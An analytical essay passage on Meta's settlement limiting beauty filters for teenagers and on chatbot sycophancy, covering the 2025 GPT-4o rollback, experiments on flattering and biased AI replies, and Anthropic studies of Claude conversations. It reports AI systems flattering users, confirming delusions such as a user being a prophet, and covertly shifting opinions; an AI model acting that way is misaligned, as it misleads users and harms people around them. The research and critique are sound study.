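Lerner has also tried to "fix" her nose with AI. Reshaping a nose clearly mimics the result of surgery, but it is unclear whether software that carries out any typed request counts as a filter. Meta can review a filter once before releasing it, but an AI editor makes a new picture for every request, so Meta would have to check the requests or compare the faces before and after. The settlement doesn't apply if a teenager uses another company's editor and uploads the result. NPR points out that nothing prevents people from filtering pictures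 elsewhere and posting them on Instagram or any other platform.

The rule also doesn't stop teenagers from seeing other people's filtered faces. A girl who can't reshape her own cheekbones on Instagram may still scroll past many adults who have reshaped theirs. If the harm comes from comparing her face with a filtered version of it, blocking the filter is the right place to start, but it doesn't address comparison with other people.

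### Criticisms of the settlement

David Greene, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, asked NPR what happens if the states disagree. One state might accept a filter that lifts the eyebrows while another thinks it terrible. An eyebrow lift is also hard to classify under the definition, because surgeons perform it but tweezers and a pencil can produce a similar look. A letter giving examples would help only if the 47 attorneys general could agree on them.

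Solari objects that states which want to define a beauty filter "should define what is beauty", and that any definition will become outdated as fashions change. The settlement partly avoids this problem. Making a nose smaller takes surgery whether or not small noses are in fashion, so the second condition doesn't require anyone to decide which noses are beautiful. "Extreme make-up" depends more on fashion, since make-up that looked extreme ten years ago may now be ordinary.

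Kelly Frasier, who co-wrote a study of social media and adolescents' body image, thinks legislators are wrong to focus on filters and would prefer broader rules on AI for minors. She told NPR that filters will probably be obsolete within a few years because teenagers will be able to create whole artificial worlds around themselves. She may well be right about the technology, but a legal test based on what software produces could apply to new tools better than one based on how it works, as long as the law isn't limited to "filters".

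Others object to the settlement as a whole. Kopp (2026) argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and will keep designing for attention. This limits what the settlement can do, because a company that profits from changing how users feel about themselves can look for another way after it removes one filter. EPIC wants action on the use of personal data. Nearly every state attorney general has since urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

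Scepticism also comes from the other direction. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement With State Attorneys General*, from the free-market think tank AEI, says the filters and like counts "ostensibly" harm some teenagers' sense of self-worth. That qualifier is fair, given how little research there is on teenagers.

Meta (2026) presents the agreement as a new standard for the industry and asks TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The summary at the top of its announcement covers time limits, night-time blocks, muted notifications and parental controls, but does not mention the filters.

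### Rules on other platforms

TikTok already stops under-18s from using beauty filters, according to NPR, while Snapchat doesn't restrict them. NPR links to an announcement TikTok made for its European users, so teenagers elsewhere may have different rules. YouTube told NPR that it has no filters.

These differences weaken any single company's restriction. A teenager who can't use a filter to reshape her face on Instagram can use one on Snapchat and post the result to Instagram. The extra step will still deter some people, as defaults do, and those who take it have made a more deliberate choice. But the girls who most want the filter are also the most likely to look for it elsewhere, and they may be the ones the rule is meant to protect.

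Meta has a commercial reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules, since it would otherwise lose users to them. It is also right that a shared rule would work better. Some of the settlement's other terms reflect this. The daily limit, for example, drops from two hours to one if other platforms agree to similar terms.

### What evidence would justify a limit for minors?

None of the experiments on filters focused on adolescents, so anyone who wants proof before restricting teenagers will have to wait. Whether to wait depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Suppose a share $q$ of teenagers who use a filter suffer a harm of size $h$, and the rest get enjoyment worth $b$ from it. Removing the filter does more good than harm if

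$$q\,h>(1-q)\,b$$

If the harm to an affected girl is 20 times as large as the pleasure another girl gets, removing the filter is worthwhile once the share of girls harmed, $q$, exceeds $1/21$, or just under 5%. The figures are invented, but they show why an average effect isn't enough to decide whether to restrict filters. A modest average could come from a small effect on everybody or a severe effect on one girl in 20, and the case for a limit is much stronger if the effect is severe for a few. Researchers would need to count how many teenagers get much worse and stay that way.

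A teenager probably loses little enjoyment under the settlement. She keeps the puppy ears and the smoothing, and can have the rest when she turns 18. An eating disorder, by contrast, can last for years. So it seems reasonable to restrict the strongest filters on the evidence of adult experiments, expert advice and accounts like Lerner's, even though none of it is enough to prove that filters make teenagers ill. The same reasoning wouldn't justify keeping teenagers off social media altogether, because they would lose far more.

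A limit that rests on weak evidence should come with a plan for getting better evidence. Researchers could compare teenagers in Ohio with teenagers in Texas before and after February 2027, but the settlement will also give teenagers in Ohio a time limit, night-time restrictions and no like counts. If they feel better, researchers won't know which change was responsible. Comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds has the same problem, because all these rules stop applying at 18.

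Researchers could get better evidence by finding out now which teenagers use the strongest filters. If the filters are harmful, these teenagers should improve more than classmates who never used them, and the difference should be larger in Ohio than in Texas. This comparison is imperfect because heavy filter users may also spend more time on the app and so benefit more from the time limit. A randomised trial among volunteers aged 16 and 17, with their parents' agreement, would be more reliable.

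### Does the same argument reach adults?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may stop people from harming others but may not force them to do something for their own good, a principle he did not apply to children. On this view, "paternalistic" is a serious objection to a rule for adults but hardly one to a rule for 13-year-olds, whom adults already stop from buying alcohol and getting tattoos. Zuckerberg used the word to defend a policy that covered both groups, but the objection works only for adults.

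It also matters who imposes the restriction. A state that bans a filter takes the option away from everyone, but if a company stops offering one, people can go elsewhere, as they can when a shop stops selling cigarettes. Meta also has no obligation to supply any particular filter. The charge of paternalism is therefore weaker against a company's own decision than against a law, though it gains some force when the company is as large as Meta.

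The case for restricting filters only for teenagers rests on the idea that they are less able than adults to judge the risk and to resist pressure from their friends. The experiments tested adults, so they can't show that filters hurt teenagers more. A 17-year-old may judge the risk better than many adults, and any age limit will be unfair to some people on either side of it.

Philosophers distinguish between soft paternalism, which means intervening when someone doesn't understand what she is choosing, and hard paternalism, which means overriding a choice she does understand. Many of the measures that would help adult filter users are soft, such as a before-and-after button and an honest warning. Stopping an adult who has both and still wants a smaller nose in her selfies would be hard paternalism.

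An adult can try a filter for a week, notice how she feels when she looks in the mirror, and stop if she feels worse. This partly answers the objection that a warning is no use to adults who don't know whether they are among the people who get hurt, which even the virtual make-up experiments couldn't establish. Trying a filter won't work as a test for everyone, since an adult might not notice a slow change in her standards, but it still gives her better information about herself than a regulator has.

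A better argument for restricting adults' filters is that doing so could benefit other people. A shared limit could free people from having to use filters to keep up. Teenagers also see adults' filtered faces, however strictly a platform limits the filters teenagers can use themselves. Neither reason is paternalistic, so Mill's principle doesn't rule them out. But nobody has shown how many adults would vote for such a limit or how much adults' filters affect teenage viewers, and a ban would also take the filters from people who simply enjoy them. Until there is such evidence, limits on the strongest filters should apply only to people under 18.

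## Chatbots that change how users see themselves through words

The filter rule in Meta's settlement covers only faces, but software can also make people look better in words. As with a beauty filter, a user can give a chatbot something of her own and get back a more flattering version. If she skips her sister's birthday dinner, quarrels with her about it, and tells the chatbot her side, the reply may describe her as sensibly protecting her free time. If she pastes in a clumsy essay, she can get back an elegant one, and if she describes a weak business idea, the chatbot may call it brilliant.

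*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The simplest kind is factual, as when a chatbot accepts a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a broader kind, in which the chatbot approves of the user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user, as when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and it replies that she did what was right for her.

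### How training can reward flattery

A chatbot runs on a language model, a network that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous number of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. Engineers first train it on a broad set of ideal replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

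A simplified version with two signals shows how this can go wrong:

$$\text{reward}=w\times\text{quality}+(1-w)\times\text{approval}$$

Suppose an honest reply about the birthday dinner scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and quality the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.64, but if approval makes up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply wins whenever approval counts for more than 40%. These figures are invented, but they show that training can favor flattery even if nobody at the company wants it, as long as users like it and their approval counts for too much.

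### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

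The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away. The case is good evidence that user approval can contribute to flattery, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

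OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model, but their approval would not reveal the problem if they preferred flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

OpenAI also applied this alteration by default. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, although 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A user whose business plan ChatGPT called brilliant that week had no way of knowing that the previous version might have praised it less.

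Other companies' training may not have the same fault. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a preference model in *Who's in Charge?*, a study done at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. A preference model is a network that scores replies during training by predicting which ones people would prefer. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 prompts that invited a bad reply, such as one confirming a doubtful belief or making a moral decision for the user, and selected the 360 most likely to get one. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of these prompts and kept the one the preference model scored highest.

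If the preference model favoured bad replies, choosing from more replies should have raised the share of bad ones, but the share hardly changed. This preference model therefore gave Claude little incentive to flatter people, though it also did little to discourage flattery.

### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues measured how common flattery was by comparing replies from 11 models and from people to 3,027 requests for everyday advice. They counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned. The human rate was 39%, and the models' was "48% higher". The paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate, so this probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The calculation excludes replies that took no explicit position, which left only 885 replies for the typical model.

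Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. This is less damning than it sounds because, as their 2025 preprint explains, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random choices would have favored the writer half the time. A better test would give a model each sister's account of the birthday dinner in a separate conversation and check whether it sided with each of them in turn.

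The team ran its model tests between March and August 2025, so the rates describe older models. The three experiments on people should date less quickly, because they tested how flattery affects users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. In each experiment, some people got approving responses and others got disapproving ones.

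| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between approval and disapproval, in points on seven-point scales. In the live chat, people's average certainty of being right was about 5.2 with the approving chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. The live chat had smaller effects than the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels.

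Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The researchers did not check whether people in the live chat later apologised to anyone.

A likely reason for the difference is that the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The woman who skipped the dinner may read several kind paragraphs about her needs and nothing about her sister, who cooked for eight people.

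Participants rated the approving replies as 9 to 15% better in quality and trusted the approving chatbot more. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair", at about the same rate as people who talked to the disapproving one. Telling participants that a reply came from AI made them trust it less, but the reply changed their judgement of the conflict just as much. Labels on retouched pictures similarly lowered people's opinion of the source without removing the pictures' effect.

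A serious problem in interpreting these experiments is that the researchers told the disapproving chatbot in the live chat to treat the participant's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The one-point difference could therefore mean that flattery made people more certain, that criticism made them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

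### Political opinions and self-ratings

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, some with a version that challenged them, and some with a version with no special instructions. A comparison group talked about cats and dogs.

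People's opinions became more extreme and more certain after they talked to the validating chatbot, and less so after they talked to the challenging one. The second experiment, which used GPT-5 and included 1,019 people, extended this to abortion, immigration and healthcare.

Rathje and colleagues also found that the validating chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is the most direct evidence here that a chatbot can change someone's self-image, and it is a little alarming that the chatbots only had to agree with people about politics to do it. Participants thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

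The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Some chatbots offered facts that supported or opposed the person's view, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts changed people's opinions the most, and validation most increased their enjoyment of the conversation. A company could therefore remove every compliment from its chatbot and still leave users overconfident, because the chatbot could keep choosing facts that support their views.

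Another experiment had the opposite result. Human Progress quotes the summary of a study in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations drawn from economics and the social sciences. The AI adviser used flattering language and gave more reasons for the user's initial preference than against it, yet on average its advice moved people away from that preference. Most experts the researchers surveyed had expected the reverse.

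The two results may be compatible. People have usually already thought of the reasons for their own side, so a few good reasons against it could affect them more than a longer list in favour. If so, whether a chatbot leaves out the other side matters more than whether it is agreeable.

### Biased writing suggestions

A writing assistant can change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

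Some of the same researchers later joined Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University in two more experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all in favour of testing, and could accept one by pressing tab. Others read a list of the same arguments before writing, and a third group had no help.

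People who wrote with the assistant's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments can't explain the whole difference. The roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion also moved towards the assistant's position. They may differ from the rest, since they chose to refuse, but many of them probably disagreed with the suggestions, which makes their shift more surprising.

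The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The team had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so it could see whose had changed. People who used the biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the comparison group did not. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

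The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning might have to appear beside each suggestion to have any effect. The experiments measured only short-term changes, and she notes that they can't show exactly why people's opinions shifted.

One explanation she offers is that people work out what they believe partly by reading what they have written. If that is right, the assistant acts like a filter, because it alters something users have made and they then treat the altered version as evidence about themselves. This explanation fits less well with the people who accepted none of the suggestions, unless the suggestions still influenced what they typed.

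A sycophantic chatbot pushes each user further towards the opinion they already hold, while a writing assistant with biased suggestions pulls all its users towards the same opinion, much as a beauty filter makes faces look more alike.

### How flattery could build up

Flattery can mislead people without saying anything false. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule behind some numbers. A sycophantic AI can give them real examples that fit their guess and leave out those that would disprove it. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule had to deal with numbers they didn't expect.

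One group of 105 people worked with an ordinary GPT model that the researchers had not told to flatter anyone. Their confidence in their guesses rose by 5.4 points on average between the first and third rounds ($d=0.24$). This effect is small, and people varied widely. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 40% of the group became less confident.

A simple calculation shows how small effects could add up over a longer conversation. Suppose the woman who skipped the dinner thinks it equally likely that she behaved well or badly. She believes that an honest adviser would take her side 70% of the time if she had behaved well and 40% of the time if she had behaved badly. If she asks four such advisers independently and all of them take her side, the odds that she behaved well become

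$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^4\approx9.4$$

or about 90%. But if she asks a chatbot four times and it would have taken her side whatever she had done, its replies tell her nothing and she should still be at 50%. Her arithmetic is right for honest advisers, and her mistake is to treat the chatbot as one of them.

United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even a perfectly rational user can get caught in a spiral. The user suspects, for example, that they have found a secret pattern in stock prices, and the chatbot agrees. The user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, the chatbot agrees again, and so on. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require a gullible or mentally ill user, but it can't show how often spirals happen.

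People also reconsider mostly when something disagrees with them. When Glickman and Sharot asked people to judge groups of faces with an AI system's help, participants changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. A chatbot that always agrees removes most of the occasions when its user would have reconsidered.

### What happens in real conversations

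Sharma and colleagues looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They checked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality or lead her to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had other Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In about one in 2,100, there were signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential, assuming that its users and replies resemble Claude's.

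Less serious problems were much more common when people talked about their lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss her marriage.

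Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude could distort a user's picture of reality, and outright invention was rare. The distortion was most often about what somebody else was thinking, but it was also frequently about the user's own identity and abilities. In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed that a user was a prophet or a god, using words like "CONFIRMED". Most conversations of this kind escalated as users built on each reply, as the theoretical model would predict.

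Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". They had presented an altered version of themselves, much as someone does with a filtered dating photo, and then didn't recognise it.

The classifications are only roughly accurate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. The team also saw one conversation at a time, so it couldn't tell what people did afterwards unless they mentioned it later in the same chat.

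In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, though not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. People can't mark a chatbot down for misleading them if they don't know it has. The share of conversations with these problems rose during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

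*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a newer measurement of sycophancy. Anthropic searched about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 for those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

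The 9% is consistent with the much lower rate of severe cases. It covers any sycophantic behaviour, but only in conversations where people asked for guidance, whereas the earlier study measured serious distortion in all kinds of conversation, including requests for computer code.

After Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on material about relationship guidance, the model was sycophantic on that subject half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic tested its own model with its own classifier, so an outside check would be useful, but the result suggests that developers can reduce flattery considerably when they try.

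### Filters and chatbots compared

A chatbot that flatters its user resembles a beauty filter in some ways but not in others:

| Question | Beauty filter the user chose | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an original to check against? | Yes, her face in the mirror or the unedited photo | Her draft, if the chatbot rewrote an essay, but nothing comparable if it judged her conduct |
| Does she know about the alteration? | Yes, though she may miss details | Often not |
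| Is it personal? | Only partly, since everyone gets similar changes | Yes, the reply depends on what she has told it |
| Does it accumulate? | She can use it every day, but each picture starts from her real face | Yes, each message can build on the last reply |
| Can she question it? | No, but she can switch it off and compare | Yes, but the answer may flatter her too |

The chatbot in the second row is more like a phone that secretly smooths its owner's selfies than a filter she chose. The user may know that chatbots tend to flatter people, but she can't tell which sentences in a particular reply are flattery. Under the four-premise test for manipulation, a flattering reply can therefore be manipulative even when it leaves her happy, if the company intended the effect or didn't care whether it served her.

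The experiments on chatbots also show how people respond to an alteration they don't notice, which research on filters has mostly missed. People who wrote with biased suggestions changed their opinions while believing that nothing had influenced them. This makes it more plausible that hidden changes to pictures affect people too, although opinions about an issue like fracking are very different from opinions about one's own appearance.

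The finding about labels applies better to chatbots. Women who knew that a picture was retouched still felt worse after seeing it, and writers who knew that an assistant was biased still moved towards its position. The two sets of experiments used different materials and measured different outcomes, so a single flawed method is unlikely to explain both results.

A beauty filter can widen the gap between how a user sees herself and how she would like to be (the actual–ideal gap), because she knows the slimmer face isn't hers and her own face seems worse by comparison. Flattery from a chatbot should narrow that gap, because she believes what it tells her and thinks better of herself. Evidence that filters make some people dissatisfied with their looks therefore doesn't show that flattering chatbots make people dissatisfied with themselves.

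Flattery from a chatbot is likely to harm users by making them overconfident, and much of the harm may fall on other people. For example, a woman who is told she was right to skip a dinner may feel fine and never apologize to her sister. People who use beauty filters still see their real faces in the mirror every morning, but a person with an inflated view of her business plan may not find out until she has spent her savings on it.

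A chatbot that rewrites a user's work could have an effect similar to a beauty filter's. A student who compares her essay with a polished version of it may start to think she writes poorly. None of the experiments described here tested this. Researchers could test it by giving each student a rewritten version of their own essay, a rewritten version of someone else's, or their own essay with only the spelling corrected, and then asking how well they think they write.

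Users can also question a chatbot, which they can't do with a filter. The woman could ask for her sister's side of the story, or start a new conversation and describe the dinner as her sister would. If the chatbot then sides with the sister, the woman learns that its first verdict was worth little. But Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations that distorted users' picture of reality, the users rarely tested what Claude told them. Asking is also less reliable than a filter's before-and-after button, because the button shows the original, while the chatbot only produces more text.

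### Encouragement and bluntness

Encouragement without flattery can give users a more accurate view of themselves, as when a chatbot points out what works in a decent essay that a student thinks is terrible. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that even sycophantic replies can provide emotional support in the short term, but that repeated praise may lead to overconfidence and emotional dependence. This long-term prediction is plausible, but the experiments described here don't test it, because they measured people's reactions to a single conversation or writing task.

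A blunt chatbot can also distort a person's self-image. In the live-chat experiment, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to find fault whatever the participant said. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, the team deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably done nothing wrong. The chatbot may have made them feel guilty for no reason. This would be worst for someone whose partner already blames her for everything. She could become more willing to apologise to him.

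A chatbot can flatter users by being blunt about other people. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Such judgments sound tough and independent, but they also imply that the problem lies with someone other than the user.

Tests of sycophancy can miss excessive harshness. Every writer in the Reddit posts was in the wrong according to the community, so a chatbot that condemned everyone would have had a perfect score. A fair test also needs cases where the user is right, and should measure errors in both directions:

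$$\text{bias}=\text{average of (rating the chatbot gives}-\text{rating the work deserves)}$$

A positive result means that the chatbot flatters people, and a negative one means that it is too harsh. Several teachers could agree on the rating an essay deserves, but there may be no agreed rating for a quarrel between sisters. That is a good reason for a chatbot to describe the other sister's possible view of the quarrel before offering any verdict.

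## Rules for an assistant that edits images or comments on its user

An assistant that can edit a photograph and talk about it is a filter and a chatbot in one. A woman may ask it to crop a portrait, and it could narrow her nose along the way and then tell her she looks wonderful. The research on filters, defaults and flattery supports seven rules for such an assistant, though it supports some much better than others:

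| Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Make no unrequested change to a person's appearance | Mostly argument |
| Name an edit by what it does, not as an "improvement" | Argument alone |
| Keep the original one tap away | Experiments for the problem, argument for the remedy |
| Do not propose flaws to fix | Argument, with indirect support from experiments |
| Give an honest assessment when the user asks for one | Experiments, though not on looks |
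| Apply stricter settings for minors | Mostly argument |
| Measure effects on users after release | Argument, and one well-documented failure |

### The reasons and the costs

**Unrequested changes.** An editor should not retouch a woman's face or body without asking, because how she looks in her own picture is her decision. People often keep settings they never chose, so an editor that retouches by default will alter many faces whose owners didn't want it. There is almost no evidence on whether unrequested edits hurt people more than requested ones, so the rule rests on the argument that the decision is hers. It is little trouble for users, since anyone who wants smoother skin can ask for it. Brightening a dark photograph also changes how a face looks, so a workable boundary is to allow corrections for light and noise that treat the whole picture alike, and to ask before changing the face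 or body in particular.

**Names.** A user who taps "enhance" knows that the software's maker thinks the result is better, but not what will change. Google's site for app designers, Material Design (2020), recommends labelling the strength of retouching with numbers, symbols or simple terms such as "low" and "high". Android Authority gives "skin texture, under-eye tone, and eye brightness" as examples of proposed changes that Google's camera would list for users. Google has since become less careful. According to 9to5Google, the company promotes the newer touch-up tools in Google Photos as "subtle enhancements", and one of them is called "heal", which suggests that something was wrong with the skin.

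Nobody seems to have tested whether neutral names make users feel better, and the experiments on retouching labels give some reason to doubt it. Labels that named the altered body part seemed to increase dissatisfaction among women who already disliked their bodies, and a notice reading "jaw narrowed by 8%" might do the same. An assistant can limit this risk by describing an edit once, when the user chooses it, rather than each time she opens the picture. She still needs that description because she can't agree to an "enhancement" without knowing what it is.

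Viewers in the detection survey mostly failed to spot slimmed and smoothed faces, and people who saw AI-edited photographs misremembered the originals. This is good evidence that people lose track of what was real. The claim that a button showing the original would help rests only on argument, since no experiment has tested one.

The button also lets users flick between two versions of their face, which is the self-comparison that worries researchers. The app should therefore show the original only when the user taps, rather than play a before-and-after animation. Friends who receive the picture would learn from the original too, but a woman who has hidden a scar may not want them to see it, so she should decide whether to include it.

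**Flaws.** An assistant that points out uneven eyebrows may create a worry its user didn't have, and its provider gains from every extra edit. The virtual make-up experiments offer a little indirect evidence. The make-up lowered confident women's view of their looks only when the researchers had told them to study their faces, and a list of features to fix also encourages users to study their faces closely. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, and nobody has tested an assistant that lists flaws.

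This rule might lead an assistant to keep quiet about something useful. To avoid that, the assistant can mention only what the user could fix before taking another picture, much as a decent friend mentions the spinach between someone's teeth but not the shape of the teeth. Health is an exception, so if a mole looks worrying, the assistant should suggest seeing a doctor rather than editing the mole out of the picture.

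The rule that an assistant should give **honest assessments** has the best experimental support. Approving chatbots left people surer that they were right than disapproving ones did, and validation also led people to rate themselves more highly. These experiments were about quarrels and politics, so applying them to looks or drawings assumes that people respond to praise in the same way there. The drawbacks are that honesty can hurt and that users rate flattering replies more highly. The rule covers only assessments the user asks for, not unsolicited comments on their appearance.

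**Minors.** No filter experiment has focused on adolescents, so the case for stricter settings rests on weighing the harm of restricting too much against the harm of restricting too little. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) includes body image and disordered eating among the subjects on which ChatGPT should take extra care with 13- to 17-year-olds. The company is also introducing software that predicts a user's age. When the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version, which adults can leave by verifying their age.

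That policy gives many adults the stricter version by mistake. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the software correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the adults. It then flags 90 teenagers and 90 adults, so half of the people who get the stricter version are adults. These figures are invented, but adults will make up a large share of the people flagged whenever teenagers are a small minority of users. This is tolerable if the stricter version only declines to reshape faces and bodies or to rate anyone's looks, and still crops, brightens and adds dog ears. It would be much harder to defend if the stricter version were useless.

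Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, it ran a trial in which users seemed to like the new model. But a company can't tell whether its image editor makes people dislike their faces by asking whether they enjoyed using it. A randomised trial like the one Meta could have run on surgery filters would show this, provided the company asked people about an unedited photograph of themselves and looked separately at those who felt worst. Such a trial costs money and delays the tool for some customers. The company may also not want to know the result, which is probably the main reason it needs a rule requiring one.

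### What developers have written

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), five values now organise the Spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

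The new version lets a model take a particular side if someone asks it to, but the model shouldn't infer that request from what the person seems to want to hear. OpenAI (2025) wrote more bluntly in the previous version that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", and also ruled out white lies. Both versions support the rule on honest assessments.

OpenAI committed not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec and found this commitment unchanged. A camera that silently smoothed millions of faces would be operating at scale, but the clause doesn't define manipulation, so it is unclear whether the camera would be manipulating anyone.

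Mowshowitz quotes a passage on autonomy from the new version that warns against two opposite mistakes: a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about her later opinion as a decision she has already made. A request to reshape a nose is a similar case.

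None of these clauses mentions a photograph of the user. The closest to a rule on unrequested edits is the one on side effects. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the assistant to report side effects that the request didn't clearly imply and to get confirmation before doing anything beyond the request. Smoothing a woman's skin when she only asked to have a stranger removed from the background plainly requires confirmation. Under the new guidance on context, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model also shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is. If a woman asks for smoother skin in one wedding picture, the assistant shouldn't smooth it in the next one unasked.

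The Spec conflicts with these rules in two places. Most of its clauses are defaults that a company building an app on OpenAI's models can change. In one example from the 2025 version, a company has its chatbot avoid saying which model it runs on, and OpenAI counts the evasive answer as correct. A camera company could presumably tell a model to smooth every face and not mention it. OpenAI's separate usage policies might forbid this, but the company could override the Spec's default. Mowshowitz found the order of authority essentially unchanged in 2026, and side-effect control has moved from a rule that nobody could override to one that users can. The rule against unrequested changes should be harder to override than that, because the person it protects is often not the one giving the instructions.

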